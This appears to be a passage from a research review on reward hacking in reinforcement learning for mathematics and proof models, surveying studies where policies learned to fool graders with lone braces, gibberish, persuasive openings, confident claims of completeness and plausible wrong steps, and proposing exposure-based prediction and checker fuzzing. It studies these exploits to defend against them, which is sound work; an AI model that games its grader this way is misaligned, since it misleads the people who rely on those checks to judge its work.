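After about 450 training steps, the reward from the fine-tuned checker rose sharply while correctness according to GPT-4o fell. The checker was accepting outputs that were just a single symbol, such as an opening brace, or a long stretch of gibberish, and the policy had learned to produce them. This collapse did not happen with the original checker, which was less accurate.

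The exploited checker also limited the policy's real performance. The policy trained with it averaged 55.6% at its best on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 57.3% with the original checker and 55.0% with only the rules. On a science benchmark, a policy trained with the fine-tuned checker scored 35.9%, slightly below its 36.4% before training, while training with only the rules raised the score to 41.4%.

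After seeing these exploits, Huang and colleagues tested several checkers with 13 kinds of deceptive answer on 471 problems. The table shows how often three of these kinds worked.

| Checker | Precision | Recall | Persuasive opening accepted | Empty symbol accepted | Gibberish accepted | Exploited in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original distilled model | 0.68 | 0.49 | 22% | 24% | 21% | no |
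| Fine-tuned version | 0.73 | 0.62 | 35% | 30% | 11% | yes |
| general-verifier | 0.90 | 0.86 | 22% | 6% | 18% | no |
| xVerify-3B | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0% | 0% | 0% | no |

The experiment shows that better accuracy on ordinary answers does not guarantee that a checker is safe to use in training. Ordinary wrong answers are mostly plausible numbers and formulas, so a test made of them does not measure how a checker handles an answer that is only a brace. The experiment does not show that more accurate checkers are easier to exploit, since the two most accurate checkers in the table, which were also trained for the job, did not fail.

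The deceptive answers also did not perfectly predict which graders would fail in training. The original model accepted gibberish twice as often as the fine-tuned one, yet only the fine-tuned one failed. Huang and colleagues suspect that their policy was too weak to exploit the original model's flaws. Chance may also have played a part, because a policy has to happen upon a trick before it can be rewarded for it.

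xVerify-3B gives its verdict directly, without writing out any reasoning first. Huang and colleagues think this makes it harder to mislead and recommend such checkers for training. That advice may not apply to proofs. Comparing two short answers takes little reasoning, whereas DeepSeek-V4-Flash became far worse at marking damaged olympiad solutions when Ospanov and colleagues turned its reasoning off.

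*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes a similar failure on grade-school word problems. Scores from a 1.5-billion-parameter judge rose sharply while accuracy peaked early, and the policy began filling its answers with brackets and HTML tags. Penalising the policy for drifting from its starting point, or penalising large gradients, prevented the worst of this. With the gradient penalty, a weaker judge gave results as good as those from a stronger judge without it.

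### A case where the earlier test was informative

A test before training identified the safer grader in one study of medical and scientific questions. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained policies with graders that check an answer against a list of criteria, much as a proof grader uses a marking scheme. They compared the graders' decisions with those of three stronger models.

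Before training, GPT-4o-mini wrongly credited about 10% of criteria in medicine and 20% in science. GPT-OSS-120B wrongly credited about 5% in each. During training, the researchers took the criteria that a policy newly satisfied according to its grader and counted how many of these credits all three stronger models rejected.

| Training grader | Subject | Wrongly credited before training | Share of new credits rejected by all three models |
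|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | medicine | 10.3% | rose from 39% to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | science | 19.8% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | medicine | 4.8% | stayed between 15% and 21% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | science | 5.5% | stayed between 19% and 28% |

The last two columns have different denominators, since one covers all criteria and the other only newly earned credits. But training reinforces the newly earned credits, and a far larger share of them were wrong than the first test might suggest. Even the stronger grader, which looked about 95% safe, gave roughly a fifth of its new credits wrongly.

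The pattern in medicine was much the same for policies with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. An external medical benchmark also confirmed that the weak grader was harming the policy, whose scores peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of their gain by step 450. The policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B was still improving at the end.

This result is more encouraging for testing than those from the process reward models and answer checkers. The test used the policy's own answers from before training, and the mistakes that increased during training were the same types as the early ones. However, two training graders are too few to show how reliable the relationship is.

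### Wrong answers that convince other graders

A person can easily spot symbols and empty sentences. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) reports a less obvious problem. The policy kept writing normal-looking solutions, and the wrong ones became more convincing.

The experiment used grade-school word problems, with Qwen3-4B as both policy and grader. For each of 128 training problems, the model wrote four solutions and graded them without seeing the correct answer. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) then trained the model on pairs of accepted and rejected solutions to make the accepted kind more likely. A separate check against the known answers was not used in training. The model had to answer in a fixed format without reasoning at length, which kept its accuracy low.

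After two rounds of training, the grader's pass rate on 1,319 test problems rose from 0.72 to 0.94, while accuracy stayed at about 0.20. When Zhou rewarded correct final answers instead, the pass rate did not inflate and accuracy rose slightly, so the grader's marks caused the inflation, not the training method.

This grader was poor from the start. Before training, it accepted 96% of correct answers but also 65% of wrong ones. If $a$ is the policy's accuracy, $t$ the share of correct answers accepted and $\mu$ the miss rate, the pass rate is

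$$a\,t + (1-a)\,\mu = 0.21 \times 0.96 + 0.79 \times 0.65 \approx 0.72.$$

Training hardly changed $a$ or $t$, but it raised $\mu$ to 0.91. A quick test on the policy's natural errors would have shown that the grader was unfit for use, so this case doesn't show a good test result giving false reassurance.

The results for larger models are more of a problem for testing graders before training. On a smaller set of 128 problems, Qwen3-8B started with a miss rate of 0.44, the lowest of the three Qwen models in the comparison, and finished with the highest, 0.93. Qwen3-14B went from 0.60 to 0.89. A much lower starting miss rate seems to have helped more, since Llama-3.1-8B started at only 0.13 and its marks inflated less.

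Zhou also gave the trained Qwen3-4B's wrong answers to other models.

| Grader | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the training grader) | 65% | 91% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma all accept | 44% | 55% |

The graders not used in training also accepted more of the wrong answers afterwards. Requiring all three families to agree did not solve the problem, and using their agreement as the training reward raised the share of wrong answers that passed from 41% to 73%. These results are stronger evidence for shared blind spots than the exchange of errors between GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Opus 5, because here the errors came from a policy in training. They also mean that checking a training run with a different grader can miss exploitation.

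In a repeat of the experiment with Gemma-3-12B as both policy and grader, the grader's miss rate rose from 0.54 to between 0.75 and 0.82 in three of five runs and did not rise in the other two. The runs differed only in their random seeds. If 60% of runs with a grader end in exploitation, a researcher who tries only one run has a 40% chance of seeing nothing wrong. This is a reason for caution about the clean results described here that come from a single run, including those with Huang and colleagues' checkers.

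Qwen3-4B accepted only 1.2% of wrong answers when it had to write down its own answer before comparing it with the policy's, but still accepted 72% when it was merely told to recompute the answer. In a related version, the grader solved the problem without seeing the policy's solution and accepted only matching answers. Used as the training reward, this version accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. The grader must be able to solve the problem, however, and there must be a single answer to compare, but two sound proofs of the same theorem may have nothing in common. Zhou leaves open-ended work like this for future research.

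The pass rate can exceed the policy's accuracy $a$ by at most $1-a$, so a grader's marks can inflate less when the policy is more accurate. When Zhou let the policy reason at length, its accuracy was around 0.8 and the pass rate was only about 0.1 higher. Research-level proofs are more like the low-accuracy case, because most attempts fail and there are many wrong proofs for a grader to reward.

Other experiments have had mixed results on whether rewarded errors always spread. In a controlled test in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, GRPO raised the share of accepted responses from 69.5% to 99.4% while correctness fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. The change took only 320 sampled responses, but more than half of the accepted responses were already wrong at the start.

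In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained small coding models with tests that let some wrong programs through. The share of reward that went to wrong programs did not grow over 400 steps, and the final models scored only 0.2 percentage points lower than models trained with much stricter tests. The wrong programs that passed looked like honest attempts, and the untrained models had already produced the same wrong outputs. The models may have been too small, or the training too short, for anything worse to develop.

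### Training on full written proofs

Developers of proof-writing models have done less to measure exploitation, though Shao and colleagues made a serious effort to check their grader when they trained DeepSeekMath-V2. They first trained the grader on model-written proofs that experts had marked 0, 0.5 or 1. If the expert's mark was $s$ and the grader's was $s'$, its reward was $1 - |s' - s|$.

The grader could still earn this reward in full by giving a bad proof the right mark for an invented reason. Shao and colleagues therefore trained another model, a meta-verifier, to check whether the problems the grader named existed and justified the mark. When they included the meta-verifier's score in the grader's reward, the average quality score of the grader's reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its marks stayed equally accurate. The meta-verifier also produced these quality scores, so part of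 the rise could come from the grader fitting its reports to the meta-verifier's scoring.

As the policy improved, the grader needed new training data. Shao and colleagues generated many separate reports on each new proof and used the meta-verifier to check any problems the reports named. If the meta-verifier confirmed enough of the reports with the lowest mark, the proof received that mark. If no report found a genuine problem, they labelled the proof fully correct. In the last two rounds, this process replaced human labelling entirely.

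Repeated reading should catch flaws that the grader misses by chance. But a flaw that it misses every time will be labeled "correct", and the next version of the grader will learn to accept it. Shao and colleagues checked the automatic labels and found that they agreed well with expert judgment, which suggests that such flaws were uncommon but cannot rule out rare ones.

The best evidence that DeepSeekMath-V2 did not simply learn to fool its grader is an expert review of its final proofs. Experts read the highest-scoring proofs for 24 competition problems and found complete solutions to five of six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and 11 of 12 from the 2024 Putnam competition. This is a demanding check, because choosing the highest-scoring proofs from a large pool would tend to select any that exploit the grader. But it covers few problems and only the finished system.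 Shao and colleagues report no planted-error test, and no expert marks from successive stages of training that would show whether the grader began scoring proofs too highly.

Qu and colleagues chose the grader for QED-Nano by comparing its marks with others. They used 438 solutions that people had graded, and a second set with four solutions to each of 60 training problems, which Gemini 3 Pro had graded. For each problem, they subtracted the average mark from every solution's mark, then measured how far the grader's results were from the reference ones:

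$$\text{error} = \text{mean}\,\bigl|(r_{ij} - \bar r_i) - (r^*_{ij} - \bar r^*_i)\bigr|.$$

Here $r_{ij}$ is the grader's mark for solution $j$ to problem $i$, and $r^*_{ij}$ is the reference mark. This measure suits GRPO, which also compares solutions to the same problem. If a grader gives every solution one point too many, neither the measure nor the training changes.

On the second set, the error was 1.19 points out of 7 for GPT-OSS-20B and 1.16 for GPT-OSS-120B. Changing the prompt made more difference than changing the model. On the human-graded solutions, a strict prompt reduced GPT-OSS-20B's error from 1.56 to 1.21. But such an average treats overmarking and undermarking alike, and it would barely change if the grader always accepted a flaw that was rare in the sample.

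After training, QED-Nano also did better on tests that did not use the training grader. The last stages of training raised its score on ProofBench, graded by Gemini 3 Pro, from 33% to 45%. Its score on another set of olympiad proofs barely changed (39.5% to 40.0%). The most reassuring result is that its accuracy rose from 57.5% to 67.5% on olympiad problems with known answers, where fooling a proof grader would not help.

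The expert reading of QED-Nano's proofs is weaker evidence than it seems, because the expert compared their own judgments with Gemini 3 Pro's marks, not with those of GPT-OSS-20B, which had supplied the reward. Gemini's marks were sometimes a little too high. The one large disagreement was over a geometry problem from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, where the expert rejected a long calculation because it contained an algebraic error and too many gaps.

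Qu and colleagues do not consider this deliberate reward hacking, because other models often tried similar approaches. But reinforcement learning can encourage errors that a model does not make deliberately. QED-Nano has a strong tendency to use heavy calculation in geometry. Comparing how often it wrote such flawed calculations before and after reinforcement learning would show whether the reward had encouraged them.

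Evidence also suggests that training can teach a proof grader more about style than about mathematics. In *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection*, Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-30B with GRPO to agree with the human verdicts in the Open Proof Corpus. The model's precision on a separate set of competition proofs rose from 23% to 54%.

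Mahdavi and colleagues also tested the trained grader on solutions to problems with known answers, half of them right and half wrong. Training raised precision only from 60% to 63%, while the share of correct solutions the grader accepted fell from 67% to 17%. The grader had become much stricter, but more than a third of the solutions it accepted still had the wrong answer. Mahdavi and colleagues suspect it had learned to recognise surface features of bad proofs, such as missing justifications.

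The training data makes this plausible. On the corpus's test set, Mahdavi and colleagues got 65% of verdicts right with a rule that doesn't depend on the proof's reasoning. The rule rejects every proof for a problem that mentions a triangle, and accepts any other proof only if it contains a row of three dashes. It works because models often fail at geometry, and because the OpenAI models that write more correct proofs tend to separate sections with dashes. A grader that learns to associate dashes with correctness could reward a policy for adding them.

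Stronger graders also pass flawed proofs. Mahdavi and colleagues asked GPT-5 to judge 48 proofs of two hard olympiad problems. All 48 contained critical errors, but GPT-5 passed seven. Giving it a reference solution or taking a majority vote over five readings did not help. If a policy had produced these proofs in training, the seven that passed would have earned all the reward on these problems.

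Training a grader can also damage the reasoning behind its verdicts. To prevent this, *ProofVerifier* adds a second judge that checks the grader's explanations for abnormal text. In one stretch of training, this judge flagged between 0.6% and 2.0% of outputs. The grader's accuracy on new proofs continued to rise with its reward, and training stayed stable for more than 300 steps.

Formal proofs do not entirely prevent a policy from exploiting its grader. *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (2026) reports that, while training a model to write Lean proofs, the pass rate surged around step 80 because the policy had found ways to satisfy the reward program without giving a genuine proof. The developers wrote a stricter program to inspect the structure of each proof and resumed training from step 80, and the surge did not recur. They could fix the loophole because the rules of a formal proof are explicit,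 whereas there is no equivalent fix for a model grader that accepts bad arguments.

No published study appears to have measured how well a grader detects planted errors in full written proofs and then had experts judge the correctness of a policy's proofs as it trained against that same grader. The evidence linking error detection to correctness during training therefore comes from short solutions, final answers and other subjects. Evidence for defences against exploitable errors is also limited. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable graders in reinforcement learning, the support for each defence comes from only one policy, judge or task.

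### Four classes of policy-found error

The errors that policies have found fall into four rough classes, and a single output can belong to more than one.

**Vacuous text** has no mathematical content. Examples include a promise to solve the problem step by step, a lone brace, and gibberish. These outputs are easy to recognise, so reading a few samples during training should be enough to notice them. Planted-error tests leave them out, but adding blank, repetitive and meaningless "proofs" would take almost no effort.

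**Style** covers features that raise the mark without improving the argument, such as brackets, HTML tags and the phrasing that Skywork favoured. Harmlessly edited controls are meant to detect sensitivity to these features, but they mostly involve small changes to ordinary prose. Skywork's results show that a policy's style can go well beyond such changes. Rephrasing the policy's proofs during training and grading them again is a better check, because it starts from whatever style the policy has developed.

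**Plausible wrong content** looks like a normal solution but contains a false step, as in Zhou's experiment. This class most resembles planted errors, and it is probably the hardest to notice during a training run because other graders may accept the same mistakes. QED-Nano's flawed geometry calculation is a possible example in a full proof.

**Omission** means that the policy leaves out something the task requires and the grader gives credit anyway. In *OPD Before RL* (2026), a policy trained with lists of criteria increasingly claimed that its answers met them, even when the requested derivation or explanation was missing, and the grader could give these answers high scores. At one point, the grader gave full marks to all eight answers on 41% of prompts, so scoring by the criteria no longer separated complete answers from incomplete ones on those prompts.

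The most common mistake that Mahmoud and colleagues found was also an omission. In a third of the more than 53,000 cases where a grader wrongly credited a criterion, the criterion had two parts and the answer satisfied only one. In another 18%, the grader inferred a claim that the answer never made. The weak and strong graders made nearly the same mix of mistakes, although the weak one made about seven times as many.

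Marking schemes for proofs often contain items with several parts, such as the two equations and the conclusion in the polynomial problem. A grader that finds all three may count the proof as having used $r_1 \neq r_2$. A planted-error test can cover this case, but it is much harder to plan for a policy that replaces the whole derivation with a confident claim that the proof is complete.

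## Predicting before training which flaw will be exploited

A flaw earns reward only if the policy writes it and the grader misses it. A planted-error test measures how often the grader misses each kind of flaw. To predict which flaw will spread, a researcher also needs to know how often the policy writes each kind.

### Why the miss rate changes when the grader does not

The overall miss rate is a weighted average, as it was for types and contexts of error. If each flawed proof contains one error, class $c$ makes up a share $w_c$ of the flawed proofs and the grader misses a share $\mu_c$ of that class, it is

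$$M = \sum_c w_c\,\mu_c.$$

The experimenter chooses the weights $w_c$ in a test, but in training they depend on what the policy writes. The table gives an invented example in which about half of the policy's proofs are sound.

| Error | Share of the test | Share of all the policy's proofs | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted case | 50% | 0.1% | 20% |
| Unjustified step | 50% | 30% | 5% |
| Wrong strategy | 0% | 20% | 60% |

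The grader's miss rate is 12.5% on the test but 27% on the policy's flawed proofs. The test contains no wrong strategies, so its result would be 12.5% whether the grader caught every wrong strategy or none.

Training then changes the weights. As an extreme case, imagine that the next version of the policy writes flawed proofs in the same proportions as those the grader has just accepted. Each class's share becomes $w_c\mu_c/M$, and the new miss rate is

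$$M' = \frac{\sum_c w_c\,\mu_c^2}{M} = M + \frac{\text{Var}(\mu)}{M},$$

where $\text{Var}(\mu)$ is the variance of the class miss rates across the policy's original flawed proofs. In the example, wrong strategies grow from 40% to 89% of the flawed proofs, and the miss rate doubles from 27% to 54%.

The two graders from the start of the report both catch 95% of errors, but they differ in the variance. One misses every kind of error equally often, so its variance is zero and its miss rate stays at 5%. The other always misses a single kind, and its miss rate jumps to 100% in one round. GRPO changes the policy more gradually, but it also favours the flaws that the grader accepts most often.

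### Exposure

Propensity, $p_c$, is how often the starting policy writes flaw $c$. Exposure is propensity multiplied by miss rate, $p_c\mu_c$. If the policy writes $N$ proofs per training step, the grader rewards an average of $N p_c \mu_c$ proofs with the flaw at each step.

At 256 proofs per training step, the grader rewards the deleted case in the table $256 \times 0.001 \times 0.20 \approx 0.05$ times a step, or about once every 20 steps. It rewards the unjustified step $256 \times 0.30 \times 0.05 = 3.84$ times, 75 times as often, even though it catches 95% of unjustified steps and only 80% of deleted cases. Someone using the planted-error test to choose what to fix would work on deleted cases, which would hardly affect the reward. The grader rewards the wrong strategy, which isn't in the test, about 31 times per training step.

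### An experiment with seeded answers

In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) tested whether exposure predicts which flaw a policy will exploit. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on mathematics problems with whole-number answers. The only reward was the verdict of a language model that compared each answer with the stored one. The flaws were 14 kinds of empty or formulaic answers that some graders accept even though they do not solve the problem.

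The policy almost never wrote such answers on its own. Only 19 of 174,760 sampled responses fitted any of the 14 patterns, so even a grader that accepted every one would have rewarded fewer than 0.03 per step. The researchers therefore raised the propensities before reinforcement learning by fine-tuning the policy on 2,000 of its own correct answers, some of which they had replaced with answers that fitted the patterns. Each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples. They rotated these percentages across three starting policies, so that each pattern appeared once at each percentage.

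To calculate exposure, the researchers measured how often each grader accepted each pattern on 471 problems and how often each starting policy produced it in 4,000 samples. They then ran GRPO for 300 steps with 256 responses per step. The 36 main runs used seven graders and included three control runs without seeding. A pattern counted as exploited if the share of test outputs that were wrong answers of that kind and that the grader accepted rose by at least five percentage points in two evaluations in a row.

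In all 12 runs where the policy exploited at least one pattern, it first exploited the pattern with the highest exposure. That pattern had the highest miss rate in only six of these runs, and in five it had neither the highest miss rate nor the highest propensity.

Lyu and colleagues also measured how well each score separated exploited patterns from unexploited ones, using AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen exploited pattern has a higher score than a randomly chosen unexploited one. Perfect separation gives 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

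| Score | AUROC (24 runs with four main graders) | Runs where it picked the first exploited pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 0.974 | 12 of 12 |
| Miss rate | 0.937 | 6 of 12 |
| Propensity | 0.847 | 2 of 12 |
| Static accuracy (lower accuracy = higher risk) | 0.379 | cannot rank patterns |

Miss rate does nearly as well as exposure on AUROC, probably because many patterns are easy to rule out by either measure. The difference is much clearer when the task is to pick a single pattern.

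Static accuracy, the grader's accuracy on the policy's ordinary right and wrong answers, did worse than guessing at predicting which flaw would be exploited, partly because it gives every pattern the same score for a given grader. Policies exploited one of the more accurate graders, the fine-tuned checker that had failed for Huang and colleagues, in all three runs on hard problems. They exploited the less accurate model it was fine-tuned from in only one of three runs, the one in which that model's top exposure was highest.

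Exposure also roughly predicted when exploitation would begin. Each exploited pattern earned between 234 and 804 rewards before exploitation began, so patterns that earned rewards faster were exploited sooner. In the runs with the four main graders, policies exploited no pattern whose exposure was below 1.92 rewards a step. This threshold correctly predicted whether exploitation would occur in eight of nine runs with the three other graders.

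The 12 successful predictions are not fully independent, because the runs started from only three policies. Six further runs each started from their own policy and had only two seeded patterns, which together made up 3% to 3.8% of the fine-tuning examples. The researchers chose each pair so that exposure predicted a different pattern from either miss rate or propensity, and they recorded their predictions before training. Exposure predicted the correct pattern in all six runs.

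In another four runs, they blocked one pattern with a rule and predicted what the policy would exploit instead. They were right three times. In two of these runs, they had blocked the pattern that the policy originally exploited, which delayed exploitation by only 10 steps in one run and 20 in the other. Fixing the most exposed flaw may therefore delay exploitation only briefly if another flaw is almost as exposed.

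### Why exploitation happened only on hard problems

Of the 24 runs with the main graders, half used easy problems, which the original policy had solved in five to seven of eight attempts, and half used hard problems, which it had solved in one or two. All the exploitation happened on hard problems, although the graders accepted the empty and formulaic answers equally often on both.

The advantage formula given earlier explains this. If the grader accepts a share $q$ of the responses to a problem, each accepted response gets an advantage of $\sqrt{(1-q)/q}$. Early in training, the vulnerable graders accepted about a fifth of responses on hard problems and nearly two-thirds on easy ones. An accepted empty answer therefore got an advantage about 2.6 times as large on hard problems as on easy ones.

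A pattern also loses ground whenever the grader rejects it, because a rejected response gets $-\sqrt{q/(1-q)}$. If the grader accepts the pattern with probability $\mu$, its average advantage is

$$\mu\sqrt{\frac{1-q}{q}} - (1-\mu)\sqrt{\frac{q}{1-q}} = \frac{\mu-q}{\sqrt{q(1-q)}}.$$

This is positive only if the grader accepts the pattern more often than it accepts the policy's average response. A pattern that passes half the time is therefore reinforced on hard problems, where the average response passes less often than that, and discouraged on easy ones, where it passes more often.

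Lyu and colleagues multiplied this average advantage by propensity, and the product predicted exploitation slightly better than exposure did, with an AUROC of 0.993. The average advantage also helps explain the one wrong prediction in the runs with a blocked pattern. The grader accepted the predicted pattern 30% of the time, but it also accepted 26% of ordinary responses, so the policy had little to gain from using the pattern. The improved score still did not predict which pattern the policy exploited.

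The same correction matters for proofs. The unjustified step in the example earned 3.84 rewards per training step, but it appeared in about 77 proofs, and the grader rejected about 73 of them. On a problem where the grader accepts 20% of proofs, the flaw's average advantage is $(0.05 - 0.20)/0.40 \approx -0.38$, so training makes it rarer. On a problem where the grader accepts only 2%, the average advantage is about $+0.21$, and the flaw can spread. Training makes the wrong strategy more common in both cases. A low miss rate therefore protects against a flaw spreading, except on problems where the grader accepts almost no proofs.

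### Later takeovers

Exposure did not predict what happened after the first pattern had taken over. In six runs, the policy later exploited another pattern, and in all six the grader accepted that pattern more often than the first.

The formula for average advantage explains this too. Once the first pattern fills most of each group, the share of accepted responses, $q$, approaches that pattern's acceptance rate. After that, only a pattern with a higher acceptance rate can gain. In one run, the two seeded patterns started with exposures of 4.55 and 1.24 rewards a step, and the grader accepted them on 69% and 86% of the audit problems, respectively. The policy began exploiting the first pattern at step 40 and the second at step 170. By step 300, the second had replaced the first.

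The worst-case miss rate, which a search against the grader tries to find, therefore matters more as training continues. But a flaw can be exploited only if the policy still writes it occasionally. In another run with two patterns, the one with the higher miss rate disappeared from the policy's output before it could become dominant.

### Other influences on whether a flaw spreads

The damage also depends on how compatible the rewarded habit is with correct work. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models on arithmetic with a checker that also accepted any answer containing a chosen word. When the word was "Certainly", the policy learned to open with it and still did most of the arithmetic correctly, so accuracy rose but levelled off too early. When the word was "python", the policy learned to write something like a program followed by an invented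 result, and accuracy collapsed to almost zero.

To measure this fit, the researchers calculated each response's advantage using the correct marks, then averaged it over the responses containing the rewarded pattern. When this average was negative, common patterns led to collapse, while rare ones usually faded because they could not compete with correct responses.

A lower miss rate did not always improve training. One checker accepted wrong answers within a certain distance of the right one, above or below it. Another accepted them on one side only, so it made strictly fewer mistakes at the start, but training with it went worse, apparently because the policy learned to overestimate or underestimate consistently. In proof grading, accepting a confident claim of completeness in place of a derivation seems much more harmful than overlooking a missing citation, even if it happens less often,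 because it rewards giving up on the argument, whereas a good argument can still lack a citation.

The training set-up also matters. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) studied when cheating becomes dominant in programming tasks. Their 325 runs included tasks where the policy could earn reward by writing its own tests. Policies that cheated more often before training sometimes took longer to reach the point where they cheated in half of their responses. For the same starting policy, the timing also depended on the learning rate, the number of attempts per problem and the order of the problems. Putting easy problems first made cheating dominant earlier. The researchers suggest this is because the hard problems, where honest successes are rare, were then concentrated at the end.

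They then built a simulator that tracks how often a policy gives correct, cheating and other responses to each problem. After fitting it to ten runs with a smaller model, they predicted when cheating would typically begin in eight new set-ups with an error of about 11%, compared with 24% for estimates from five real runs of each set-up. These results suggest that a threshold like 1.92 rewards a step will not hold in every set-up. This does not contradict the results of Lyu and colleagues, who compared patterns within the same run, where the set-up is the same for every pattern.

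Before training small coding models with weak tests, Zhang sampled 16 programs per task from the untrained model and counted how many passed the weak tests but failed stricter ones. This count predicted which tasks would give unearned rewards, with a rank correlation of 0.80. On the tasks it flagged, 46% of rewarded programs failed the stricter tests, compared with 2% on the others. However, a flaw may not spread even if it is frequently rewarded.

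Yet the overall share of such programs did not grow, probably because the tests rewarded right and wrong passing programs equally, so training could not distinguish them. Every passing program failed the stricter tests in only 12–14% of the groups that had a passing program.

### The theory of verifier errors

When a grader's mistakes are random, its average error rates are enough to predict the general course of training. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) finds that the outcome depends on the detection rate minus the false alarm rate. If the difference is positive, errors mostly slow learning. If it is zero or negative, further training has no effect or makes the policy worse. Unlike random mistakes, systematic ones can be exploited, because a policy can learn to write whatever the grader consistently misses. The survey *Checking the Checkers* calls the lack of an equivalent theory for these exploitable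 errors the largest gap in the field.

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* fills part of this gap. It treats training as a smooth process with a fixed verifier that never rejects a correct response. Responses fall into three groups: correct ($G$), wrong but accepted ($H$) and rejected ($N$). For each group, let $s$ be the direction of change in the model's parameters that raises the group's log-probability fastest, and let $h$ be the share of accepted responses that are wrong. That share grows exactly when

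$$(s_H - s_G)\cdot(s_G - s_N) + h\,\lVert s_H - s_G\rVert^2 > 0.$$

The term containing $h$ is never negative. It grows as errors become more common among accepted responses, so exploitation can reinforce itself. The other term depends on what the policy learns from correct responses. The direction $s_G - s_N$ makes correct responses more likely relative to rejected ones. If this direction raises the likelihood of accepted errors even more than that of correct responses, this other term is positive.

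Suppose sound proofs have a more polished style than rejected ones. Learning that style might help a polished but wrong proof even more than a sound one. If learning from sound proofs instead makes the errors less likely, the term is negative and can outweigh the other term.

In simulations of a simple problem, the outcome depended on what share of accepted responses were wrong at the start. At 10%, correctness rose along with the reward. At 30%, it rose and then fell, and at 50% it fell throughout.

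The paper also proves that no one can detect accepted errors from the training record alone, because the responses, marks and gradients would follow the same pattern whether or not every accepted response was correct. A rising reward is therefore no evidence that the grader is working.

Information about correctness from another source can be very effective. In the digit-replacement task, ordinary GRPO left only 2.2% of responses correct. The researchers also tried checking accepted responses against the true answers and adjusting each update to make the errors they found less likely. Correctness rose to 97.2% when they checked every accepted response and to 95.2% when they checked a random quarter. A program could provide exact labels automatically in this task, but labeling each proof would take an expert's time or rely on another imperfect grader.

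### Fuzzing a checker before training

*Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) borrows fuzzing from software testing to find a verifier's weaknesses before training. A program generates wrong responses according to rules, such as stating the right number and then giving a contradictory final answer. It sends each response to the verifier and to a stricter version. If only the ordinary verifier accepts the response, that verifier probably has a bug.

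Ray tried this on verifiers with deliberate bugs. A mathematics checker that took the first number in a response as the answer accepted 83% of the wrong responses. Requiring a clearly marked final answer reduced this to 23%, and reading numbers more strictly reduced it to zero, though Ray notes that the zero applies only to the generated cases.

The bugs were also very easy to find by trial and error. Randomly trying responses from a fixed set of templates found an exploit in the mathematics checker within two attempts in 94 of 100 trials, and within four in all of them. A search that kept and varied the templates with the highest reward reached an average reward of 0.97, while the stricter checker accepted only 15% of its responses. Neither search trained a language model, so these results show how quickly reward exposes a bug once exploiting responses are available, but not how often a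 policy would write them.

A verifier can also get a perfect result for the wrong reason. A standard tool for checking structured data accepted none of 80 wrong responses, but only because it could not read any of them. A proof grader that rejected damaged proofs because of their formatting would look equally safe.

Experimenters usually have no stricter program to compare a proof grader with, but they can plant errors instead, because they then know that the proof is wrong. Like fuzzing, this method can estimate the miss rate $\mu_c$ but not the propensity $p_c$.

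### Estimating propensity for proof flaws

The seeded-answer experiment is much simpler than proof grading. Its graders compared short answers with a stored answer, while a theorem can have many valid proofs. A program could recognise each pattern because the pattern took up the whole response. A proof flaw is usually a small part of a longer argument, and the grader's chance of missing it depends on the surrounding text. The propensities came from deliberate seeding, and a larger policy might find flaws outside the 14 patterns. A proof flaw can still be exploited only if the policy writes it and the grader misses it, but the experiment's thresholds and timings may not apply to proofs.

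To estimate the policy's propensity for each flaw, researchers could sample proofs from it just before reinforcement learning, using the same problems, prompt and sampling settings as in training. They would then have to label the flaws, and *Can LLMs Prove Robotic Path Planning Optimality?* offers one possible set of labels.

This 2026 benchmark separates logical errors, such as missing edge cases, reversed inequalities and unsupported inferences, from errors such as adding an assumption or proving a narrower claim. It allows for several errors in one proof.

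When a proof contains several errors, a labeller has to decide which ones matter. Kong and colleagues had experts mark "fatal" errors, which invalidate the argument, separately from "recoverable" ones, which a small correction would fix. Without this distinction, a harmless slip could look like a flaw likely to be exploited because it often appears in sound proofs that the grader rightly accepts.

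Language models can do some of the labelling. In *Mathematical Proof as a Litmus Test* (2025), a model sorts failed proofs into more than ten classes. People checked only its judgments of whether each proof was correct, so its class labels are less certain.

*ProofVerifier* describes a way to label large numbers of whole proofs as correct or incorrect. Three models made five judgments of each proof, and the researchers kept the proof only if all five agreed. People then checked samples from each combination of problem source, prompt and proof-writing model. They rejected 12 of 30 combinations, and in the other 18 they agreed with the models 94.3% of the time on average. This took under 100 hours of human work, compared with an estimated 1,200 or more for labelling everything by hand.

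However, this method is risky for estimating exposure. Dropping the proofs that models disagree about removes many of the difficult cases. As with the automatic labels for DeepSeekMath-V2, proofs with a flaw that the models always overlook will also count as correct, so the estimate will leave out the flaw that the training grader is most likely to miss.

Expert labelling avoids this but takes far longer. At the pace of the experts in QEDBench, labelling 4,000 proofs would take about 3,000 hours. Exposure counts only flawed proofs that the grader accepts, so researchers could run the training grader on all 4,000 proofs and give experts only the ones it passed. If it passed 400, the experts would need about 300 hours. If 20 of those 400 relied on an unproved lemma, that flaw's exposure would be $256 \times 20/4{,}000 = 1.28$ rewards a step.

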